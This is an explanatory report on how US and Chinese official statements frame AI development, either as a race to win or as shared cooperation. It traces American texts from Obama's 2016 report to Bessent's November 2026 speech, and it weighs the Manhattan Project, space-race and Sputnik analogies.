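# Race or Open Cooperation: How US and Chinese Official Statements Describe AI Development

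## What is meant by a race framing and a cooperation framing of AI?

US officials often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China that the United States must win. Chinese officials, at least when they address foreigners, describe AI as something that countries should build and govern together. Two plans from July 2025 show the difference. On 23 July the Trump administration released the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its full title begins "Winning the Race", and in it three senior officials wrote that the United States and its allies must win a contest for "global dominance". On 26 July a conference in Shanghai issued China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which presents AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity".

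The American wording uses a race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one side will win and the other lose. The Chinese wording uses a cooperation framing. It presents AI as a technology whose benefits and risks are shared, and which countries should develop and govern together.

### What a frame does

The word "framing" comes from communication research, where scholars long used it loosely. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave the definition that many of them now start from: to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (more noticeable or memorable) in order to promote a particular problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American news. In that frame, the problem was distant civil wars, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgement was a condemnation of atheistic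 aggression, and the remedy was US support for the other side.

The two July 2025 plans fill in those four parts roughly as follows.

| Part of the frame | Race framing | Cooperation framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A rival may gain dominance in AI and set the world's standards | Poorer countries may miss the benefits of AI, and its risks cross borders |
| Cause | Competitors are racing abroad; regulation slows companies at home | Technology barriers and a digital divide |
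| Judgement | American leadership is good for Americans and their allies; losing it endangers national security | AI should serve all of humanity, and fairness requires wide access |
| Remedy | Cut regulation, build data centres, sell American AI to allies, tighten controls on chips | Share technology and data, agree common standards, work through the United Nations |

The Chinese account of the cause is the weakest part of the comparison. The plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", but it does not say who put the barriers up, and it names no individual country. Entman allowed for this, since a frame need not contain all four parts. The American plan is more explicit, though it also leaves much for the reader to infer from the premise of a race. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Emmie Hine, a researcher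 at the Yale Digital Ethics Center, counted only three substantive references to China in the American plan.

The remedies also overlap more than the table suggests. Both plans back open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The White House plan supports them partly for their "geostrategic value", since they could become global standards in some fields. The Shanghai plan says open-source work makes AI easier to access and use. A policy of openness can therefore fit either frame, and the policy alone doesn't show which frame its backers hold.

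Frames also work by leaving things out. Entman recalled that before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders debated whether to go to war immediately or impose sanctions first and go to war later, but hardly discussed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A race framing could similarly narrow debate, since officials can disagree fiercely about which chips to sell to China without anyone asking whether there is a race to win. The cooperation framing also leaves things out. The Shanghai plan doesn't mention military AI, and Hine points out that China's talk of serving people everywhere omits domestic critics and the Uighurs of Xinjiang, whom the state monitors with AI.

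Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how much wording can matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent preferred it. But the choice was hypothetical and had only two options, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers.

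### Four contests that go by one name

The White House plan says near its start that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will have the power to set global standards and will gain economic and military benefits. This describes three contests, one over standards, one economic and one military. Other writers use "AI race" to mean a fourth, the race to AGI.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions set a higher bar. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), for example, compares AGI with the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an American speech on the subject may only be about AI like today's chatbots.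 The argument for racing to AGI is that AI that can do AI research could improve itself quickly, so the first country to reach AGI might reach superintelligence well before any other and use that lead to dominate the world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China accepted enough of this argument to recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. But the competitors are largely companies, so *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the corporate race, in which firms rush out products to keep their position, separately from the military one.

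In the strict sense, an arms race is a buildup of weapons or strategic capability by two rivals in response to each other. Arms races usually stem from a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to feel safe make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. AI fits this pattern awkwardly. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an essay from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon, and predicted many arms races among many countries instead of a single one between the United States and China. AI is also harder to measure than planes and missiles, which each side can count. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, which could leave both sides confident of winning a war.

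Economic competition is about sales, investment and productivity. In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle distinguishes competition between companies from competition between countries. The leading American and Chinese firms compete for market share, which one firm can gain only at another's expense. Coyle thinks it misleading to view countries the same way, because AI has broad uses and can raise growth in many economies at once.

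The two countries are also rivals over standards and influence, competing over whose technical rules other countries adopt, whose models they build on, and whose proposals succeed at the United Nations. The White House plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In the Shanghai plan, China seeks support from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America that Chinese diplomacy addresses as a group. In this contest, an offer of cooperation can be both sincere and a competitive move. Hine thinks China's language is probably a mix of real conviction and diplomatic strategy, which seems right as far as a text's wording can show.

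Some policies affect several of these contests at once. Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. They restrict a rival's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, and a shortage of compute can hold back an army, a cloud business and an AGI project. Progress in each contest still needs separate evidence. If developers download a Chinese model more often than its American competitors, the model has gained influence and perhaps customers, but those downloads do not bring China closer to AGI or strengthen its military.

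### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

A contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses, and positive-sum if both can end up better off, though not necessarily by the same amount. Market share is zero-sum because shares must total 100 percent, but knowledge usually is not. For example, if a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes a cheaper way to train a model, one in San Francisco can use it the next week.

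States care about their military power relative to each other, so even though AI may help two economies grow, one may feel threatened if the other grows much faster. Rendall and colleagues trace the worry that uneven growth leads to war back to Thucydides. They also describe an outcome that neither label covers, in which the winner of a race to superintelligence loses control of it and everyone is harmed, including the winner.

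Analysts disagree about whether the American-Chinese contest as a whole is zero-sum. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that Verity Harding, who directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University, argues that AI has no finish line after which one nation has "won". By contrast, Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game*, written for an Austrian foreign-policy institute in cooperation with the defence ministry, that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two leading powers. He considers the deciding factors to be compute, talent and the quality of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Other states, in his view, can get by without building such models.

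Späth also observes that open models have tended to close the gap with the frontier within months. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and can pass on some of its abilities. He uses the pattern to explain how smaller states keep access to advanced AI, but it weakens his claim about the two large ones, because the winner's advantage is unclear if others soon reach the same point. The claim is strongest if AI begins to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes permanent, and people who disagree about the race often disagree about whether that will happen.

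### Talk of a race and an actual race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the race narrative, which describes AI development as a race, from an actual competitive race to develop AI. They assessed the risks of both, including cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative partly reflected real shifts, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

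Speeches and strategies are enough to show that a race narrative exists. Showing an actual race requires at least two parties who are trying to win, and signs that each is speeding up because of the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh made the point about two competitors in a later essay, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. A government might talk of a race that its supposed rival has not entered, or race in secret while praising cooperation.

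The narrative could also cause the race. Suppose officials in Washington say that China is racing and increase spending to stay ahead. Officials in Beijing see the spending, conclude that the United States wants a decisive advantage, and increase their own. Washington now has the evidence of a race that it lacked at the start. This is a security dilemma that begins with official statements, and it is what Harding means when she calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

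### How much weight an official text carries

Among the American texts considered here, executive orders carry the most weight. They instruct federal agencies and have legal force until a president revokes them, as Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. A strategy, such as the July 2025 plan, ranks lower. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan is not an executive order; an order that Trump signed that January required officials to write it. The White House describes the plan as a set of policy recommendations, although it names the agencies that should carry out many of them.

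Commission reports are advisory, so when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, it did not bind Congress or the president. Speeches and social media posts, such as Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), show how a leader wants the public to see AI. They can prompt officials to act quickly, but they have no legal force.

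Congressional hearings need the most careful reading because many of the witnesses are company executives with something to gain. A Senate committee called its May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), so the race framing was in place before anyone testified. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives linked unfettered AI development to American values and that some senators then did the same. Such testimony is poor evidence of government policy, though it does show what companies argue to Congress.

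In China the issuing body matters at least as much as the wording. The Communist Party's leadership sets the general line, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into plans that ministries and provinces must act on. One of these is the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which set a goal of world leadership by 2030. Speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, also rank high because officials below him take them as guidance. Ministry plans come next. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees economic planning, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Because these departments issued it, the plan carries more administrative weight than a conference declaration would.

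The Shanghai plan of July 2025 is closer to such a declaration. It calls on "all parties" to act but assigns no task to a Chinese ministry and sets no deadline. American officials wrote their July plan largely to direct their own government, while the Chinese plan addresses other countries. It would be fairer to compare the American plan with the State Council's instructions to Chinese officials.

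Foreign Ministry briefings mostly repeat the government's established position for foreign reporters. KBC's *Toward a Shared Future* quotes a briefing in which the spokesperson Guo Jiakun called AI "a global public good", restating the Shanghai plan almost word for word. Readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting, are more informative than briefings when both governments' versions are read together. Each government chooses what to include, so if a promise appears in only one readout, it may be that only one side believes it was made.

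## How have US leaders and official documents described AI development?

Over ten years and three presidents, American officials first described AI as a field the United States led, then as a competition it might lose, and finally as a race it must win for the sake of "dominance". The change was uneven. Donald Trump's 2019 order has more in common with Barack Obama's 2016 report than with Trump's own 2025 documents, and in November 2026 Trump's Treasury secretary spoke of both competition and shared risk in the same speech.

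### Leadership and competition, 2016 to 2024

Obama's White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. The report makes 23 recommendations and does not describe any country as a rival. It calls for agencies to fund long-term research and exchange information with foreign governments. One recommendation hints at competition by asking the government to monitor AI milestones in other countries. A companion research plan showed that China had already overtaken the United States in the number of scientific papers on deep learning, the technique behind today's models.

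Trump's first order on AI, Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, has "Maintaining American Leadership" in its title. In it he called continued leadership "of paramount importance" to the economy, national security and shaping AI around American values. His 2017 National Security Strategy had labelled China and Russia "revisionist powers", but in the AI order he named neither country and warned only of "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" that might acquire American technology. He told agencies to favour AI in their research budgets and to open government data to researchers, but did not give them new funding for this work.

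In March 2021, the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence named China as America's rival in AI. The commission wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could surpass it as the world's AI leader within a decade. Congress had created the commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and the other members included executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, companies that could expect to sell the government much of what the commission recommended. The commission asked Congress to raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also wanted talks with Beijing on how AI might affect a military crisis, and commitments from China and Russia that only humans would authorise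 the use of nuclear weapons.

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told a conference on 16 September 2022 that the United States had until then tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. For the most basic ones, such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". This is perhaps the most consequential change of wording in the series, because a country can stay two generations ahead while its rival progresses, as long as it progresses too, but wanting the largest possible lead gives it a reason to slow the rival down. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

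The Biden administration talked about competition, but also a good deal about safety. In March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. In his national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden asked agencies to adopt AI with "responsible speed", because otherwise the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He argued that losing the American edge would also erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide. The accompanying policies included protecting the chip supply chain, attracting foreign experts and having a government institute test frontier models. Biden treated safety and speed as compatible, a view his successor's officials would dispute.

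### Dominance and the Paris speech

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. It does not name a rival or use the word "race". But six months later, in the *AI Action Plan*, three White House officials described the same order as a call to "retain dominance in this global race".

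Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a summit that had grown out of earlier meetings on AI safety. He told the other governments that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He warned Europeans against heavy regulation and against cheap technology from "authoritarian regimes", clearly alluding to Chinese telecoms equipment. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

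Sullivan had worried about what a competitor might build, but in his speech Vance was at least as worried about what Western governments might forbid. By Vance's reasoning, a European safety rule could contribute to losing the AI race.

### The wording of the AI Action Plan

The July 2025 plan is the fullest official description of AI development as a race. It opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three White House officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They recalled that the United States had won the space race and wrote that it was "imperative" to win the AI race too.

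They said victory would bring new drugs and materials, richer media and breakthroughs in mathematics, which they summed up as an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". They called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose" and the plan a "roadmap to victory". On the day of its release, Sacks said more bluntly that the United States must win "to remain the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

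The officials never defined winning. The closest they came was having the largest AI ecosystem and making American AI "the gold standard" worldwide, and a country can hold either position one year and lose it the next. The plan describes AI development both as a race, which ends when someone wins, and as a pursuit of dominance, which has to be maintained indefinitely, without settling on either.

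The race does supply a reason for each of the plan's three parts:

- **Innovation.** Officials should find and remove federal rules that slow AI, and take a state's AI laws into account when awarding some federal funds. Companies should adopt a "try-first" culture.
- **Infrastructure.** The country needs more data centres and the power to run them, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The White House website for the plan gives China's rapid expansion of its electricity grid, against American stagnation since the 1970s, as a reason for haste.
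- **Diplomacy and security.** The government should sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", since those it turns away might buy from rivals. It should also enforce chip controls more strictly and press allies to adopt them.

The plan mentions China only a few times. In those passages, officials accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and called for testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Elsewhere they mostly wrote of "adversaries", "rivals" and "competitors". They also acknowledged that adversaries have "raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

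The plan also covers safety, but differently from Biden. It presents safety work as a way to help the country use AI faster, and none of its recommended actions call for companies to slow down. Officials acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood" and proposed research to fix that, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. They also wanted the government to test for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen the sequences ordered and verify their customers.

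The plan asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American, rival and enemy security services have adopted AI. These comparisons would be more useful evidence of a race than anything in the introduction, because they would measure the other side's progress.

Reactions at the time were mostly about who would benefit. Axios (2025) described the plan as a green light for industry "in the name of global competition", in contrast to the Biden-era focus on safety. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) quotes Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, calling it "yet another gift to Big Tech". In the same report, Rubio hoped the world would continue "to run on American technology". Fewer people questioned the premise of an AI race. The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought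 the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

When Trump presented the plan in Washington on 23 July, he said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. His officials more often say that foreign competitors have forced the race on the country.

### Rejecting global governance

On 24 September 2025, only eighteen months after the US-sponsored UN resolution, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to exert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the rejection at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he also promoted American AI exports.

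The administration was still willing to join international projects that it led or that were not binding, but it refused to give an international body authority over American companies. The day before Kratsios spoke in New York, Trump had offered at the General Assembly to lead an international effort to use AI to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. In New Delhi, the United States endorsed a voluntary declaration that China also endorsed.

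The race explains part of this refusal. A government that believes it is ahead gains little from rules that apply equally to everyone, and it could be badly hurt if competitors help write them. But Kratsios also objected because he thinks bureaucracies slow down useful technology, a reason that would apply even without a rival. His speeches do not show how much each reason mattered.

### Trump and Bessent in 2026

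By September 2026, American companies were also putting pressure on the administration. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces", though he accepted that there could be some guardrails.

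Trump used the formula again at the UN on 22 September. Innocent (2026), in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, reports that he changed it to "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" and announced that US documents would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He said the US led China by "a lot", promised not to "stifle" a technology he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and left oversight to the Justice Department. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, highlights his rejection of international control, which repeated in Trump's own words what Kratsios had told the Security Council a year earlier.

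Trump's line "Whoever wins AI wins" is also less specific than the language of 2025, when the action plan listed what victory would bring. The line is circular, so listeners can decide for themselves whether the prize is money, weapons or control of the world. That vagueness may be useful to a politician, but it makes the claim impossible to test.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific, and his emphasis has varied with the occasion. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he said it was "of utmost importance" to keep the lead over China. He also explained that the two governments were discussing guardrails to keep the most powerful AI models from criminals and terrorists (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June, he told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, and he threatened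 retaliation against anyone who used supply chains as a weapon (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Bessent gave the starkest warning in early September, at an event hosted by the right-wing news site Breitbart. If China won, he said, "there is no day after tomorrow", and if it pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) notes that Trump had issued similar warnings, aimed largely at people who wanted to restrict data centres or slow AI down. By then, communities across the country were objecting to data centres over electricity prices, water and noise.

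On 10 November, Bessent addressed the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a group that promotes ties between the countries, a week before joining Trump in Shenzhen for a third meeting with Xi Jinping. He said the objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises his plans for a dialogue on "superintelligence", in the administration's broad sense of the word. The two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He still spoke of competition, however. Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" and to "harbor no illusions" about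 the differences between the two countries.

Bessent had expressed both ideas together since May, and the Breitbart event and the gala had very different audiences, so the November speech doesn't necessarily show that he had changed his mind. The policy attached to his words did change over the year, because by November there was a dialogue with China to announce.

### What changed and what stayed the same

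The table lists the main texts in order. Some refer to leading or competing rather than winning, so the fourth column gives whatever benefit the speaker promised from being ahead.

| Date and speaker | Exact words | Rival | What being ahead brings | Policy attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016, Obama White House | "a major driver of economic growth and social progress" (of AI itself) | None | No prize for being ahead; AI brings growth and public benefits | Research funding, exchanges with other governments |
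| February 2019, Trump, Order 13859 | "American leadership in AI" | "Strategic competitors", unnamed | Security, prosperity, AI that fits American values | Research priorities, access to data |
| March 2021, National Security Commission on AI | "Winning the Technology Competition" | China, also Russia | Military defence, prosperity, the future of democracy | More research money, domestic chipmaking |
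| September 2022, Sullivan | "as large of a lead as possible" | A competitor, clearly China | Security, through control of basic technologies | Chip controls in October |
| October 2024, Biden memorandum | "responsible speed" | "Strategic competitors" | Security, human rights, democratic norms | Government use of AI, model testing |
| January 2025, Trump, Order 14179 | "global AI dominance" | None named | Human flourishing, competitiveness, security | Review of Biden's measures, a new plan |
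| February 2025, Vance | "won by building" | "Authoritarian regimes" | Jobs, freedom from foreign control | Light regulation, energy, chip factories |
| July 2025, White House AI Action Plan | "roadmap to victory" | China and unnamed adversaries | A "golden age", military power, global standards | Deregulation, data centres, exports, chip controls |
| September 2025 and February 2026, Kratsios | "totally reject" | International regulators, authoritarian states | Freedom to innovate | No global regulator, American AI exports |
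| September 2026, Trump | "whoever wins AI wins" | China | Left open | No slowdown, oversight by the Justice Department |
| November 2026, Bessent | "the demands of competition" | China, also a partner in talks | Leadership with responsibilities | Dialogue, testing methods, incident channel |

Since 2019, US leaders from both parties have said that America should lead in AI and that its lead protects its values. Democrats did as much as Republicans to turn leadership into a contest. Biden's team made the size of the lead a goal in itself, and the Senate's bipartisan AI roadmap of May 2024 adopted the National Security Commission on AI's spending target of $32 billion a year.

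The parties differ most over what the contest requires. The commission concluded that it requires public money, Sullivan chip controls, Biden testing as well as speed, and Vance less regulation. Because the same premise supports such different policies, it cannot by itself have produced any of them. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, made a similar point in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He called the American race talk "a rationalization of policy" that comes after the fact, though he allowed that some people on both sides sincerely see a race.

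That may overstate things a little for the chip controls, which make little sense without a rival to deny chips to. It fits deregulation better, since Vance and Kratsios also gave reasons unrelated to China for wanting fewer rules.

### Congress

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued for deregulation at the committee's hearing on 8 May 2025. He said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. His model was the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, and he promised a bill to let companies test AI under relaxed rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who testified at the hearing, said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Adoption can be measured, though this definition of success also suits Microsoft, which sells such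 technology.

On 25 June 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that America was "the superhero" in AI and China the "supervillain". Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, called the contest "a moral race". The two presented the issue as bipartisan at an event on export controls, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

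Congress's advisory commission on China invoked the Manhattan Project in 2024. The administration did the same in November 2025 for its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI.

Members of Congress who object have usually accepted that there is a race but disputed what follows from it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, argued in response to the action plan that competing with China should not mean becoming like China. She also objected to overriding state laws and to the mass replacement of workers. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, went further in December 2025, calling for a halt to new data centres so that democracy could catch up with what he called an "unregulated sprint". In his account, the competitors are technology companies and their owners, so the American public can lose even if an American company wins.

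After Amodei's appeal in September 2026, Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted Congress to act so that the country could "slow down" AI development. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but warned against losing the American edge over China. According to AsiaOne, neither man offered concrete steps. They disagreed about pace, and Johnson's argument left Jeffries to show that slowing down would be safe. Researchers are more likely than members of Congress to deny outright that the two countries are racing. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks the idea of a race "flattens everything".

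### The case for the race framing

American officials seldom explain their reasoning in full, but their statements provide the basis for a serious argument that does not depend on wanting to dominate anyone.

Some US officials have described a lead in AI as a security advantage because it brings earlier access to dangerous capabilities. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and whoever builds it first can choose between these uses. Mast argued that a six-day lead would let Americans find the holes in their own systems and work to plug them, while a six-day Chinese lead would give China that time to exploit them. According to the account from Banks' office, Mast concluded that "even just that little bit makes a difference". The White House officials wrote more calmly in the action plan that, because American models are the most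 capable, their risks are probably "a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess, and the government can study those risks in advance.

This is a good argument for having the best models early, and it doesn't depend on belief in superintelligence. It is a weaker argument for avoiding rules, because six days are useful only if the developer tests the model, warns the people whose software is at risk, and gives them time to install repairs, which can take large organisations far longer. So the argument supports testing before release about as much as it supports speed. Trump's policy moved in that direction in 2026. In May he postponed an order on AI because he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", but less than two weeks later he signed one asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release.

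A margin of six days is also hard to reconcile with other official statements. Trump says the US leads by "a lot", and in a clip that Brookings broadcast in June, Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially". A lead that large would leave some time for work on safety, but if a few days could decide the outcome, the lead is much less secure than Trump claims. Both can be partly true, since a country may be far ahead in chips and only just ahead in finding software flaws, but then officials need to say which lead they mean.

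The military argument starts from uncertainty about the other side. Schmidt's commission thought that defending against AI-equipped enemies without using AI would be "an invitation to disaster", because AI-enabled attacks may come faster than people can respond. If the United States holds back and China does not, America could face a stronger opponent with no time to catch up. If America presses ahead while China holds back, America will have spent too much money. Pressing ahead therefore looks prudent even if a Chinese race is unlikely, and Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter is a short version of this argument. Sullivan added that chips and AI speed up progress in many other fields, so a small lead might grow.

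The comparison leaves out two risks. Pressing ahead may itself persuade China to race, and it may produce an AI system that neither government controls, the danger that Rendall and colleagues stress. An official could accept both points and still want a strong defence, but would no longer be choosing between safety and waste. The decision would depend heavily on whether China would match American restraint and whether Washington could verify it.

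Officials of both parties also argue that the leading country's values will shape the technology, a position taken in both Biden's memorandum and the action plan. The argument has some merit because developers decide what a model will refuse to discuss. A Chinese model that avoids subjects the Communist Party censors will also avoid them when used abroad, and a government that builds its public services on foreign AI may find it costly to change supplier.

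Biden and Trump's officials disagree about which values American AI should reflect. Biden wrote about human rights and democratic norms. Trump's officials wanted the government's guide to AI risk to drop its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and wanted federal agencies to buy only models free of "ideological bias". An ally that chooses American AI for its values can't be sure which values it will get after the next election. Values also spread through use, so if Smith was right that adoption decides the contest, a cheap model that many countries run could matter more than a more capable one that few can afford.

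Bessent has also argued that the US lead makes cooperation possible. In June, in remarks that the senator's office reproduced, he said China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead". A government that is behind may well want rules that restrain the leader, and the leader has more to offer in return. But this is a US official's account of China's motives. Chinese officials also met Biden's for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States was ahead too, so China's willingness to talk is consistent with his explanation but does not show that it is right. If he is right, Washington has a reason to negotiate while its lead lasts.

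## Do comparisons with the space race, the Manhattan Project and the Cold War fit AI?

When American officials and executives compare AI to a past effort, they usually choose the Manhattan Project, the space race, or the Cold War, all of which Americans remember as victories. The comparisons fit AI in some ways, but they fit poorly on whether the contest has an end and whether anyone can measure who is ahead. The original contests were also messier than people who make these comparisons tend to suggest.

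### Who made each comparison, and why

The most literal comparison came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission described AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence. It wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill an order before almost all others. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

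Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, defended it in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both worked through contracts with industry, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. In *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, a freelance journalist called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". Kuiken's reasoning partly explains why, since a case based on the chance of a surprise doesn't depend on evidence that China is racing and is weakened little by evidence that it isn't.

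The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission soon moved on to other priorities. A year later, its top recommendation was a new body to coordinate export controls and sanctions, alongside a "quantum first" goal for 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In November 2026 it proposed security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and new conditions on chip exports. Radio Free Asia's summary of those proposals, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI programme. Kuiken still had influence, as the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists him as vice chair.

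The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment" six days after the Hangzhou AI company released it on 20 January 2025. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had alarmed Americans in October 1957 because a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Chinese technologists had already used the phrase the other way round. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that China's Sputnik moment came when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human Go players.

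People who call something a Sputnik moment usually want their government to respond. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the news about DeepSeek had come at a "really quite helpful" time, because the administration was considering tighter export controls. But unlike the Soviet government, which did not share its rocket plans with Americans, DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model, so American engineers could run and study it within days.

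Trump invoked the Manhattan Project again on 24 November 2025 in an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He described a "race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration also compared the mission to Apollo. The Manhattan Project comparison has an institutional basis, since the Department of Energy, which runs the mission, grew out of that project and still owns the project's laboratories.

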